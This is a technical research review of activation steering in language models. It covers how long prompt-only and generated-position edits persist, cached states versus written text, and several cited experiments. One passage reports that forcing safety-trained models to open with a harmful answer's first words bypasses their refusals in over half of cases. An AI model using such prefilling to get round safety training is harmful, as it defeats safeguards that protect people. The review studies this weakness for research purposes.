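Some heads attend to a steered token only under particular conditions. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the first token otherwise. A head that attends mainly to its nearest neighbours would attend to a steered last prompt token for the first few words of the answer and then abruptly stop. A whole model's curve combines many such heads, so it need not resemble the smooth decline in the uniform example.

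Attention share applies only to layers that use softmax attention. Some newer models replace some of these layers with linear attention, which keeps a running state of fixed size instead of a separate key and value for each earlier token. In those layers, how long the steering effect lasts depends on how quickly new tokens overwrite that state.

### Changes that later tokens read second-hand

A prompt-only edit changes generated positions indirectly, even though they aren't steered themselves. When a generated position attends to a steered token, its residual stream changes, and so do the keys and values it stores in the following layers. Later tokens can pick up the edit's effect from these keys and values, even if they attend little to the prompt.

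The uniform example shows how much this might add. Suppose each generated position changes by half the original edit, multiplied by the share of its attention that goes to steered positions. With a fully steered prompt of 100 tokens, the last of 900 generated positions receives 0.10 of the edit from the prompt in the first attention layer. In the next layer, it can also receive another 0.115 from the generated positions. This indirect contribution more than doubles what the position receives, and further layers could add more. The factor of one half is only an assumption, and a real model may also turn the change into directions unrelated to the behaviour.

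Barbero and colleagues give a general form of this argument, bounding how strongly a small change at one token can affect another token's final state. They add up all the routes between the two tokens through the layers. Each route contributes the product of the attention weights along it, and a change can also stay at the same position from one layer to the next. Because the result is an upper bound and ignores how the change alters the attention weights, it identifies the possible routes but not how much influence passes through them.

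### Why the layer matters for the cache

An edit changes stored keys and values only in the layers after it. In the 26-layer example from the previous section, an edit at layer 4 can therefore affect later tokens through attention in 22 layers, but an edit at layer 20 can do so in only six. The difference is greater for indirect effects, in which a generated position picks up the change in one layer and passes it to another position in a later layer. There are 231 such pairs of layers after layer 4 and 15 after layer 20.

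An edit to the output of the final layer does not enter the cache. If the experimenter makes this edit at the last prompt token, it can change the first word of the answer, and any lasting effect has to come from that word.

However, an edit at an earlier layer is not always more persistent. Only some heads respond to a given direction, and the layers between the edit and those heads may cancel or transform it. Zhu and Zhu's behavioural experiments did not test whether brief steering works better at an earlier layer than continuous steering, because they used the same layer for both, chosen from nine between 10% and 90% of the model's depth.

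### When one steered token can match an added prompt token

Prompts also influence an answer through attention to earlier positions, and this influence often lasts a long time. Zhu and Zhu therefore ask whether changing an existing token can affect an attention head the same way as adding one to the prompt.

Let t be the last token of the original prompt and p a control token that someone could append to it. For a later position with query q, let a_t and a_p be the weights of these tokens before scaling. Together they contribute a weight of a_t + a_p and an average value of

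(a_t · value_t + a_p · value_p) / (a_t + a_p)

The steered token alone has to supply this weight and average value. If a_t = 1 and a_p = 3, its weight must quadruple, and its new value must be one quarter of its old value plus three quarters of the control token's value.

Zhu and Zhu construct a vector r that does both:

r = [a_p / (a_t + a_p)] · (h_p − h_t) + x · z

The first part moves the residual stream h_t towards h_p far enough to give the right value. The second adds a direction z that changes the key's match with q but leaves the value unchanged, and x sets the weight. The theorem requires such a direction to exist, which is a mild condition in practice. A head's value vector has far fewer entries than the residual stream, so many directions do not affect the value.

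The vector r is built for one query, whereas every generated token has its own. The match still holds for a new query if its difference from the original one is at right angles to two directions: the difference between the keys of p and t, and the key shift W_K r. In a head with 128-entry queries, this leaves at least 126 dimensions in which the query can vary freely. For other queries, Zhu and Zhu prove that the difference between the two head outputs is at most the smaller of

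D and D · (2‖key_p − key_t‖ + ‖W_K r‖) · ρ / (4√d)

where D is the largest distance between any two of the original values and ρ is the distance from the new query to the nearest one that preserves the match. The error can grow in proportion to ρ, but never beyond D.

The number of generated tokens does not appear in this bound. As the answer grows, the steered token shares attention with the same new tokens as the added prompt token would, so their influence dilutes equally. Steering that matches a prompt is therefore still diluted, and if the prompt's effect lasts longer, the cause must be something outside this comparison.

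The theorem extends to several prompt tokens and several steered tokens that all receive the same vector. Each additional token can introduce another key direction that the query must not move along. With four of each, there are up to eight such directions. Steering more positions can therefore make it harder to keep matching a prompt as the query changes, even though the steered positions get more attention.

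Zhu and Zhu tested these predictions on 100 examples with OLMo 3 7B, whose attention includes the normalisation and positional encoding that the proofs omit. As they added prompt tokens or steered tokens, the number of free dimensions fell and the error generally rose. In another test, with four prompt tokens, one steered input token and three steered generated tokens, they fitted a vector to match the prompted output at one query, then moved the query away. The error was very small while the query stayed within the matching set, and grew as the query moved further out.

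The theory covers one layer and holds all other states fixed, so the two runs share the same query, earlier states and continuation. In real generation, an edit changes the states in later layers and may change the next word, after which the runs no longer process the same text. The proofs also treat one head at a time, but in a real layer one vector has to work for all heads at once. Zhu and Zhu construct an example with two heads that can each be matched separately but not together. In other cases, errors in separate heads can cancel when the layer combines their outputs.

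An ordinary steering vector also differs from r, which depends on the particular prompt, context and query. Zhu and Zhu compared difference-of-means vectors for safety with vectors fitted across all heads to imitate a safety prompt at the first generated token. The cosine similarity was positive at every layer they evaluated, but they call the directions "highly correlated" in the main text and only partially aligned in the appendix. The theorem shows that a suitable vector can exist for a particular head, not that a standard steering vector acts like a prompt throughout an answer.

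### Replacing many weak edits with one strong edit

A related result compares adding λr at many positions S with adding βr at only one of them, position j. The two interventions add the same amount to the head's output at the original attention weights if

β = λ · w_S / w_j

where w_S is the original share of all the positions in S and w_j that of position j. Suppose S contains two positions with shares of 25% and 75%. Steering only the first requires four times the strength, while steering only the second requires 1.33 times.

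The remaining difference comes from changes in the weights. If c is now the score change from adding r once, it is at most

(|c| / 4) · [D(|λ| + |β|) + (λ² + β²) · ‖W_V r‖]

The outputs agree exactly if c = 0, but the guarantee weakens rapidly as β grows. With 128 equally weighted positions and λ = 0.1, the formula gives β = 12.8. If adding r raises the score by only 0.1, adding βr multiplies the token's weight by 3.6.

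Zhu and Zhu tested this trade on OLMo 3 7B by comparing steering 128 positions at λ = 0.1 with steering a single token at various strengths. Across 100 examples from HarmBench, the predicted strength gave the smallest average difference in attention output. This supports using the formula to choose β, but doesn't show that the outputs closely agree.

An edit of fixed strength at one token can match continuous steering at only one answer length, and is too strong before that point and too weak after it. Continuous steering adds another steered position with every token, so under uniform attention the β needed to match it rises from 10λ when ten positions are steered to 500λ when 500 are.

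Normalisation limits the effect of large coefficients here too. If a vector is one tenth as long as the residual stream and at right angles to it, making it 128 times longer increases its component of the normalised stream only about tenfold, from 0.10 to nearly 1. Larger coefficients can partly compensate for steering fewer tokens, but there is a limit to how few. This partial compensation fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that last-token steering needed a more than tenfold larger coefficient before it corrupted outputs.

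Zhu and Zhu also caution that matching the attention output does not identify the best strength for controlling behaviour, because repeated edits change later states in ways the formula leaves out. In their behavioural tests, steering only the last prompt token often kept much of the control that continuous steering achieved.

### Falling attention to system prompts

Earlier research on system prompts, the instructions placed at the start of a chatbot's conversation, had linked the share of attention they receive to how long the chatbot keeps following them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different instructions. After each round, they tested whether one copy still followed its instructions, such as "Always reply in French." Averaged over 200 conversations,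 LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its instructions less and less over eight rounds.

They then measured π(t), the total attention weight on the system prompt when the model generates token t. Steering every token in the system prompt would add π(t) times the projected vector to the head's output, ignoring any changes that steering makes to the attention weights. π(t) stayed almost level within each of the chatbot's answers and dropped sharply between turns, whereas under uniform attention it would fall with every token. In a head with this pattern, the direct effect of a steered prompt would last through a long answer and weaken after each new user message.

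The evidence for this pattern is narrow. Li and colleagues show it for one attention head in LLaMA2-7B, over 12 conversations, but their behavioural results come from the 70-billion-parameter model. They note that their data show only a correlation between falling attention and weaker instruction-following.

To explain the plateaus, they prove that in a simplified transformer without MLPs or normalisation, the vectors of generated tokens stay within the narrow range of directions that the system prompt occupies. The vectors of user text can fall outside this range and widen it. The proof is about the vectors' directions and does not by itself show that the attention weight on the prompt stays constant.

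Li and colleagues also changed the attention directly, replacing π, the share on the system prompt, with πᵏ, where k lies between 0 and 1, and scaling down the weights on all other tokens. With k = 0.5, a share of 9% becomes 30%. For a similar loss of accuracy on MMLU, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its instructions at least as well overall with this change as with the system prompt repeated during the conversation, though repetition worked better in later rounds. Attention to the prompt can therefore affect behaviour, but this does not prove that falling attention caused the original decline.

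Later work gives stronger evidence for the decline in behaviour than for attention decay as its cause. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites newer evidence that compliance with instructions falls with conversation length in several model architectures, but still presents attention decay as a hypothesis. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' activations in simulated conversations and found that the activations moved furthest from the usual assistant character in discussions of therapy and philosophy. The models had no system prompt, so declining attention to one cannot have caused this drift.

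Differences between models also count against the idea that length alone causes drift. In *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of long coding sessions, some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens just before the test question brought back more of the usual assistant style in all 23 models tested. This barely lengthens a session of thousands of steps, so the exchange's position and content must matter more than the number of tokens before it.

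## Whether cached states or the written text carry the effect

An early edit can influence a much later token by two routes. The later token may attend to keys and values that the edit altered, or it may depend on words that the edit caused the model to write, just as if a person had typed them. Zhu and Zhu mention both as ways the effect of Prefix Steering could last, for instance when it still controls the format of a final answer after the model has finished reasoning. Their behavioural experiments don't separate the two.

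An effect carried by cached states tends to weaken as the answer grows and dilutes those states. The written text can sustain the effect for longer because, for example, each French sentence makes another French sentence likely.

### Separating the routes with same-text replay

In free generation, the cached states and the written text both carry the effect. Suppose an edit at the last prompt token makes a reply open with "Certainly" instead of "No". By token 200, the steered and unsteered runs differ in the cached state of one prompt token and in most of the words since. Even a one-off cache edit like that of Belitsky and colleagues acts through the cache alone only until it first changes a word in the output.

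The cache route has to be defined for identical text, because different words have different keys and values even without steering. It is the difference between the states that the model computes from a text with the edit and those it computes from the same text without it. Same-text replay measures the effects of this difference if the experimenter applies the edit at the same positions as during generation. Doing so also recreates the indirect changes at unsteered positions. If the experimenter adds no vector at the position that predicts a token, the edit can change that token's probability only through the cache.

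Vitenko ran this test on 789 answers to hard mathematics questions, totaling 1.93 million tokens. The steered model had written them with a vector against doubt added at every paragraph break, and the vector had the same norm as the residual stream. About 1% of tokens came directly after a steered break. Their median ratio was 793, equivalent to a token's probability rising from 0.1% without the edits to 79% with them. For all other tokens, the median was 1.00, and 99.1% of the ratios lay between 0.8 and 1.2. Only 30 of these roughly 1.9 million ratios exceeded 10.

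Vitenko concludes that the edited states in the cache change later tokens very little. The evidence for this is good for words inside a paragraph, because the ratios stayed close to one even though the steered model had written the text.

But the band from 0.8 to 1.2 is less strict than it looks. A probability can't exceed one, so a token with a probability above 0.83 without the edits can't reach a ratio above 1.2, and many tokens in a model's own text are that predictable. The 0.9% of tokens outside the band also number about 17,000, or about 22 per answer, and a few changed words can redirect a chain of reasoning. Reporting the ratios only where the model was uncertain would be more informative.

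A more serious limit is that the test cannot show whether cached edits helped to suppress doubt, the behaviour the vector was meant to change, up to the 50th paragraph. In unsteered answers to a separate set of questions, 96% of doubt paragraphs opened with one of eight words such as "Wait" or "But". The model generates these words directly after a paragraph break, and Vitenko steered every break. At those positions, the replay compares all the edits with none, so the ratio of 793 combines the effect of the fresh edit with any effect of earlier ones. To separate the two, an experimenter could keep the earlier edits in the replay and omit only the one at the current break.

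The result is also weak evidence about denser schedules. With 1% of positions steered, the altered states receive about 1% of attention if attention is uniform, whereas in a fully steered prompt they can receive 100% at the start. Vitenko added the vector at layer 20 of 28, so it could alter stored keys and values only in the last layers. The test covers only one direction in one model family, Qwen3.

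### Traces of the steering vector in the text

The text route can sustain an effect only if the words carry some of what the vector added. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) tested this in *LLM Self-Recognition*, though their purpose was to mark a model's output so that its source could be identified later. At every generation step, they added a random vector with 99.7% of its entries set to zero. They then fed the finished text back to the model and measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations and the vector.

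They read those activations with steering off, by feeding the text to what the paper calls a "non-steered base model". The model therefore computes every state from the words alone, so the similarity must come from the words. If steering were on, the activations would contain the vector regardless of the text, and the similarity would show nothing about the text.

The similarity rose with token position. For vectors that had not been used to generate the text, it fluctuated around zero or was negative. A small network was trained to identify which of 2 to 20 vectors had been in use, based on a single token's activations. It did little better than chance on the earliest tokens and much better on later ones.

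Ardoin and colleagues also rewrote the texts with a paraphrasing model that changed the wording and reordered the content. This weakened the similarity, but it still rose with position. The table shows how often each method correctly identified which of two vectors had been used. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Original text | Paraphrased text |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity, single tokens | 62.9% | 58.6% |
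| Cosine similarity, majority vote over the text | 84.6% | 77.8% |
| Trained network, single tokens | 90.5% | 80.0% |
| Trained network, majority vote over the text | 99.1% | 89.3% |

Some of the trace therefore lies in particular words, and some in features of content or style that survive a rewrite. A network trained on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct distinguished two vectors almost perfectly in that model's answers, but was near chance on text that Ministral 3 8B had written under steering. The researchers think this suggests that the traces are specific to a model family. Alternatively, a vector with the same entries may push two unrelated models towards different kinds of text.

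A later token can attend to more steered text, so its state reflects more evidence of the vector even if each word carries the same small amount. The rise with position therefore does not mean that steering grew stronger. Steering also continued throughout these runs, which ended at 512 tokens. The experiment shows that text can partly recreate a steering vector's direction inside an unsteered model, but not that the recreated part is large enough to change what the model writes next. Random vectors have no target behaviour by which to judge that.

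### Refusals that depend on their first words

Refusals show that text alone can have a large effect on behaviour. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to base models, which have had no safety training, and forced the answers to begin with a short refusal. They added no vector and edited no cache. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful.

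| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base, harmful answers | Gemma-7B base, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The models had presumably learned from ordinary text that a refusal is rarely followed by the thing refused. The judge checked for harmful content, so a rambling but harmless answer would also have counted as a success. Still, a steering vector that changed only the first few words of an answer could make the whole answer safe, and replaying that answer might show no effect after those words.

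Safety training seems to work in a similar way. Qi and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between safety-trained models and their base versions at each token of a fixed set of harmful answers, and found that it was far larger at the first few tokens than later on. When they forced safety-trained models to begin with the opening of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening got longer. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) describes most current safety training as having the same reliance on opening tokens.

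An effect carried by earlier text can end abruptly if later text favors the opposite behavior. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes triggering stronger refusals by inserting, partway through an answer, the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. At these inserted tokens, the internal states of harmful and harmless answers become easier to tell apart as the answer goes on. The model can therefore represent the harm in what it is writing and still continue until new tokens prompt it to stop.

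### Swapping the text and the cache

Two swaps would show how much the cached states and the written text each contribute. In the first, the model writes text under steering, and the experimenter builds a clean cache by processing that text again without the vector. In the second, the model writes text without steering, and the experimenter builds a steered cache by processing that text again with the vector. In both, steering is off when the experimenter measures the behaviour.

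With made-up figures for the share of polite replies, the four combinations might look like this:

| | Clean cache | Steered cache |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 20% | 35% |
| Steered text | 70% | 80% |

The total effect is 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points. Of these, the text accounts for 70 − 20 = 50 and the cache for the other 80 − 70 = 10. With neutral text, the cache adds 35 − 20 = 15. The two estimates for the cache differ because its effect depends on the text it is paired with. A study that runs only one swap may therefore misjudge the cache's effect.

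Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, ran both swaps. They built a difference-of-means vector from passages about pleasant states, such as relief, and unpleasant ones, such as dread. In each conversation, the model wrote a few sentences about two meaningless places, for example "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", in six turns each. Berg and Kaiser steered the turns about one zone and left the others alone. With steering off, they then asked the model which zone it would continue in, and measured

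m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone)

The more positively OLMo-2-32B had been steered, the more it preferred the steered zone. Much of this preference remained when Berg and Kaiser processed the conversation again with a clean cache, so the text alone affected the choice. The original cache generally shifted the choice further in the same direction. In the second swap, where the unsteered model had written every description, a steered cache shifted the choice by a similar amount. Random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects, centred near zero.

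The cache could outweigh the text. When the descriptions favoured the steered zone but Berg and Kaiser rebuilt the cache with negative steering, the model's preference could reverse. Asking which zone to avoid reversed the sign of the effect, which would be hard to explain if the vector had only made the zone's name more likely. When Berg and Kaiser removed the descriptions, leaving only the zone labels and empty replies, the steered cache still shifted the choice in the expected direction.

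They found robust cache effects in five of the seven models they tested, all except Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. The two estimates of the cache effect were close across the models, though they differed detectably in three models, by 11–16%. For this behaviour, the cache's contribution therefore depended little on whether the text was steered or neutral.

Training greatly strengthened the effects of both the text and the cache. Berg and Kaiser presented the same steered conversations, with and without the vector, to OLMo-2-32B at four stages of its training. Both effects were small in the base model and had nearly reached their final size after the model was trained on preferences between pairs of answers. The base models in the refusal experiment followed their opening words without such training, so the strength of the text's effect depends on the behaviour as well as the model.

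*Latent Introspection* (2026) describes another test with fixed text and a steered cache. The experimenters add a concept's vector in the middle third of the layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processes a prewritten first exchange. They then remove the vector, ask the model whether anything was injected, and measure the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The text contains no clue about the injection, so a correct answer has to draw on the cached states. In Berg and Kaiser's summary, some open-weight models can detect and identify the concept, but only with access to the cache.

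These cache effects are compatible with Vitenko's replay. Berg and Kaiser steered half of the turns in each conversation, while Vitenko steered about 1% of tokens. Berg and Kaiser also measured a single choice that bore directly on the vector and had no correct answer, whereas Vitenko's figures cover every word of a mathematical argument. If a cached edit raised the probability of one zone from 50% to 59%, the ratio of the two probabilities would be 1.18. Vitenko's test would count that as a small change, although it would alter about one choice in eleven.

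Neither swap experiment shows how long the effect persists through cached states, because Berg and Kaiser always placed the choice at the end of the conversation and did not vary its distance from the last steered turn. To measure this, an experimenter could stop steering at token 50 of an answer, build a clean cache for those 50 tokens, and let the model continue from both the original cache and the clean one. The difference between the two sets of continuations would show what the original cached states contribute at each later position, including their indirect effect through the new words the model writes. A same-text replay of the continuations could then separate out that indirect effect.

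## Experiments comparing prompt positions with generated positions

Edits at prompt positions affect the answer only indirectly, so their effects should be weaker and fade sooner than those of edits at generated positions. Experiments comparing the two support this prediction for some models and tasks but not for others. Most of these experiments score each answer as a whole, which shows whether an edit affected the answer but not how long the effect lasted.

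### Early choices of position

Activation addition, the 2023 method behind the "Love" and "Hate" example, edits a few positions at the front of the prompt. Turner and colleagues ran GPT-2-XL on two contrasting prompts of equal token length and subtracted one set of activations from the other, position by position. They multiplied the resulting vectors, one per token, by a coefficient and added them to the first positions of the user's prompt. They added nothing at the generated positions.

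The edit could still cover most of a short prompt. Turner and colleagues built one vector by subtracting the activations for "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from those for "I talk about weddings constantly". The longer sentence has seven words, and the user's prompt, "I went up to my friend and said", has eight. Both contrast sentences begin with "I", and the activations at a position do not depend on later words, so the difference at the first word is zero and the edit leaves that position unchanged.

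The steered completion mentions a wedding in its first sentence and ends on the word "weddings", 29 words in. This gives only a rough idea of how far the edit's effect extends, because Turner and colleagues showed the most compelling of three completions, and once the model has written "wedding", further mentions are likely even without steering. They also varied the layer and found that a wedding vector worked best at layer 6, where over 90% of completions contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% without steering. A completion counted if it had one such word anywhere, so this figure doesn't measure how long the effect lasts either.

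Turner and colleagues came closer to measuring how the effect changes with position in another test, which compared the model's predictions on the same web documents, about 500,000 tokens in total, with and without a wedding vector. The tokens whose probability rose most were mainly wedding-related. But they grouped the results by word rather than position, so they did not find out whether the increase shrank with distance from the edit.

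Later in 2023, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues moved the edit from the prompt to the answer. In contrastive activation addition, they averaged the activation differences over many pairs of examples and added the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt. Because this is a single vector rather than a sequence of vectors, it can be added at any number of positions. The effect of any one edit also doesn't need to last, since the vector is added again at each new token.

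### Steering a verb from the prompt and from the answer

Klerings and colleagues compared steering at prompt positions with steering at generated positions, using verb tense and aspect (whether an action is completed, ongoing or repeated). Tense and aspect suit this comparison because one word often determines them, so it is clear where the edit has to act. They computed a direction for each tense and aspect from about 1,500 labelled sentences, using a method that favours directions along which a class varies little. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on three tasks. The tasks were to write a random sentence, to repeat a given sentence after two examples of repetition, and to "translate" a sentence into another tense or aspect, also after examples.

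In the main experiment, with steering at every generation step, 94% of Llama's random sentences and 96% of Qwen's had the intended tense and were not degenerate. On the two tasks with examples, the rates ranged from 18%, for aspect, to 73%. Those examples call for a particular tense or aspect, which the steering has to override.

Klerings and colleagues then varied the position in a small case study, using two tenses and three sentences for each task that included examples. The table shows one case, in which Llama had to repeat "It is snowing." while the vector pushed towards the past tense.

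| Edited positions | Output |
|---|---|
| Prompt: all tokens of the verb "is snowing" | "It was snowing." |
| Prompt: last token of the verb | "It is snowing." |
| Prompt: end of the sentence | "It is snowing." |
| Prompt: last token | "It is snowing." |
| Answer: last position at every generation step | "It was a day" |
| Answer: the token before the verb | "It was snowing." |
| Answer: first token of the verb | "It is snowing." |
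| Answer: all tokens of the verb | "It is snowing." |

The model predicts "is" or "was" at the position of "It", so an edit there works, but an edit at the verb's own position comes after the verb has been generated. An edit at the last prompt token directly affects the prediction of "It" but can affect the verb only through the cache, which was not enough here.

The successful prompt edit is clear evidence that cached states can change a later word. The steered and unsteered answers both have only "It" before the verb, and Klerings and colleagues always took the most probable token, so neither earlier generated text nor random sampling can explain the switch to "was". It must have come from the altered states of the verb in the prompt, a few tokens earlier.

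In the case study, steering during generation worked on both repetition and translation, while prompt edits worked only on repetition. Klerings and colleagues suggest that repetition relies on continuing a pattern, whereas translation takes more complex grammatical processing. If the model copies its verb from the prompt, it will copy an altered verb too. In translation, it has to change the verb's tense anyway, so altering the source verb may not affect the result.

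Steering during generation also caused problems when it started late or went on too long. In the table, steering at every step produced the right tense, but the output no longer mentioned the snow. Similarly, when Klerings and colleagues steered Llama towards the present tense in random sentences, a sentence about a sunset over the ocean was replaced by one about a 25-year-old vegetarian. They measured such topic shifts by comparing the steered and unsteered outputs with BERTScore, which rates how similar two texts are in meaning. It averaged 0.56 for random sentences, 0.69 for repetition and 0.77 for translation, so the examples that made steering harder also kept the content more stable.

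The best place to steer a verb's tense is just before the model writes the verb, and further steering only adds side effects. The outputs were single sentences, so they don't show whether the tense would drift back over a longer text.

### Training a vector for four prompt tokens

A topic can appear anywhere in an answer, so a prompt edit has more chances to introduce a topic than to change one particular verb. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained prompt-only vectors for topics and other content, such as "terms related to biochemical compounds and their effects". Their preferred schedule edits the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. In Gemma 2's chat format, all four tokens lie outside the user's question. The first two mark the start of the text and of the user's turn, and the last two, the word "model" and a line break, introduce the answer.

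They train the direction v and the coefficient α together, which avoids a separate search for α with each new vector. For each concept, they use 72 questions with answers that GPT-4o mini wrote to include the concept, and adjust αv so that the steered model gives those answers a higher probability. In a second version, they also adjust αv so that the model favors the answer with the concept over a neutral one.

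The difficulty is that α and v multiply each other, so a change in one alters the effect of a change in the other. One training step changes the added vector by

Δ(αv) = (Δα)v + α(Δv) + (Δα)(Δv)

Bao and colleagues require that no term vanish or explode as the number of entries in the residual stream, n, grows. Their optimiser rescales the gradients, so the learning rates η set the size of each step, and the last term then requires

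η_α · η_v ≈ constant

A higher learning rate for α requires a proportionally lower one for v. The starting values should also be no larger in scale than their learning rates. Bao and colleagues start α at β√n and draw the entries of v at random with variance λ/n, where β and λ are constants chosen by search. With n = 2,500, β = 2 and λ = 1, α starts at 100 and v has a starting length of about one. In all the final runs, the learning rate for v, η_v, was 0.04 or 0.08. The learning rate for α, η_α, was usually 10 or 20 for prompt-only vectors and never above 1 for all-position vectors.

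Bao and colleagues searched over steering positions with ten concepts. Unexpectedly, the concept came through more strongly when they steered the whole prompt and nothing else than when they steered all positions. On a scale from 0 to 2, the best concept scores for prompt-only and all-position steering were 1.12 and 0.97 for Gemma 2 2B, 1.41 and 1.17 for Gemma 2 9B, and 1.58 and 1.27 for Qwen2.5-32B. Edits during generation were therefore not needed to bring a concept into an answer of up to 128 tokens. But steering the whole prompt also made the answers less relevant to the question. Editing two tokens at each end of the prompt gave the best balance between concept strength and relevance, better than editing the first four or the last four.

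The main comparison used AxBench, a benchmark in which another language model rates each answer on the concept's presence, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any rating gives a zero overall. The Gemma results cover 500 concepts and the Qwen results cover 100.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
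| Untrained difference of means, all positions | 0.297 | 0.322 | not tested |
| Trained on target answers, all positions | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Trained on target answers, four prompt tokens | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| Trained on preferences, all positions | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Trained on preferences, four prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |
| Written instruction to include the concept | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |

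The four-token vectors scored higher in all six comparisons, but the gaps on the Gemma models were only 0.02 to 0.04. Scores varied so much between concepts that each Gemma average has a standard error of about 0.017. The gaps of 0.12 and 0.13 on Qwen are more convincing, even with a standard error of about 0.035. On the Gemma models, the four-token vectors scored higher mainly because the answers stuck more closely to the question, and in several comparisons the concept was slightly weaker. For Gemma 2 2B, the four-token vectors trained on target answers scored zero on "end-of-comment markers in code" and "numerical values and their relationships".

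AxBench answers stop at 128 tokens and receive a single rating for the concept, so these scores cannot show whether it faded.

### Steering after a prompt of 1,000 tokens

Bao and colleagues also tested the vectors on a small version of GSM8K. Each prompt had five worked examples before the question and was about 1,000 tokens long, and answers could be up to 512 tokens. If attention were uniform, four edited tokens would receive 20% of it at the end of a 20-token prompt and 0.4% at the end of a 1,000-token prompt. With the 20-token prompt, their share would fall to 0.4% only after 980 generated tokens.

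The table shows results for the vectors trained on target answers. The figures for short prompts are the best results from the search with ten concepts, while those for long prompts are averages over 50 concepts with fixed training settings, so only large differences between short and long prompts are meaningful.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept score, short prompt, all positions | 0.97 | 1.17 | 1.27 |
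| Concept score, short prompt, four prompt tokens | 0.82 | 1.14 | 1.33 |
| Concept score, long prompt, all positions | 1.18 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Concept score, long prompt, four prompt tokens | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| Overall score, long prompt, all positions | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Overall score, long prompt, four prompt tokens | 0.36 | 0.49 | 1.04 |

On the two Gemma models, the four-token edit lost more than half its effect on the concept, while all-position steering lost little or none. On Qwen, the effect declined by similar amounts under both schedules and ended at the same level. Prompt-only steering scored higher overall on Qwen because its answers addressed the question better. With preference training, the four-token vector also scored higher overall on Qwen (1.08 against 0.90), although its concept score was lower (1.02 against 1.28).

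Dilution would explain the losses on Gemma, but the worked examples in the prompt could also explain them. The examples are five plain solutions that do not mention the concept, and models tend to imitate such examples, as Klerings and colleagues found when they tried to override a tense. All-position steering changes the activations on these examples as well as on every token of the answer.

In a further test, Bao and colleagues found that conflicting content can weaken prompt-only steering even when the prompt isn't long. They rewrote the questions to forbid the concept, which made the prompts 53 to 61 tokens long on average. The four-token vectors trained on target answers now scored 0.43, 0.58 and 0.71 on the three models, compared with 0.59, 0.79 and 0.91 for all-position vectors. A written instruction to include the concept scored no more than 0.13. Separating dilution from conflict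 would require lengthening the prompt with neutral text.

The reason for Qwen's better result is also unclear. Bao and colleagues attribute it to the model's greater scale and capability, which fits the improvement from Gemma 2 2B to 9B. But Qwen was the only large model in the test and comes from a different family, so its size may not be the cause.

Two of the four edited tokens come immediately before the answer's first word, however long the prompt is, so a longer prompt adds little distance between the edit and the answer. A head that attends to its nearest neighbours can still attend to those two tokens. The test therefore measures how well the edit works amid a large amount of unsteered context, which is only one of the conditions that change as an answer grows.

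Qwen solved 97% of these problems without steering, 78% with the four-token vector and 7% with the all-position vector, which renews the edit at every token. Some of the loss comes from the scoring, because Bao and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model wrote correct program code without stating the result. They also examined attention in Gemma 2 2B, for one concept and one question. Under all-position steering, several heads in the layer after the edit almost stopped attending to the words of the question and attended mostly to the first token. Under prompt-only steering, attention stayed close to the unsteered pattern.

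### Coefficient limits at different positions

Gao and colleagues found that the coefficient at which most outputs become corrupted depends on whether the vector is added to the prompt, the answer or both. The limits below are for Gemma, steered with an untrained vector.

| Positions that receive the vector | Maximum coefficient |
|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 |
| All output tokens | 50 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 |
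| All tokens | 3 |

The number of edited positions cannot explain these limits by itself. An answer contains many output tokens, yet steering them all has the same limit as steering one prompt token. Steering the prompt as well lowers the limit from 50 to 3, possibly because the model can recover from strong steering during the answer only if the question's own states are intact.

These limits describe collapse and do not measure decay. The effects of the two schedules with a limit of 50 could last for very different lengths of time, because one edits the last prompt token once and then acts only through the cache, while the other edits output tokens at every step. A high limit may mean that an edit has a weak effect from the start, that its effect soon fades, or that it does little damage for the amount of control it gives.

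The limits are still useful for designing a test of persistence. A coefficient of 4 would break most outputs when steering all tokens, but it is only 8% of the range for steering the last prompt token. Gao and colleagues avoided this mismatch by dividing each schedule's range into 25 equal steps, which are 0.12 units wide for all tokens (limit of 3) and 2 units wide for the last prompt token (limit of 50). To compare decay, it would be better to choose coefficients that produce the same effect in the first sentence, then track the effect of both schedules through the rest of the answer.

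### Why an untrained vector may fail in the prompt

Bao and colleagues argue that a vector made for all positions cannot simply be reused on a few prompt tokens. Their AxBench scores do not test this for untrained vectors, because they took the difference-of-means results from earlier work that steered all positions. On Gemma 2 2B, the untrained all-position vector scored 0.297, a trained all-position vector scored 0.736, and the four-token vector scored 0.758, so nearly all of the improvement came from training. The training method also matters, since an all-position vector trained with α fixed at 1 scored only 0.072.

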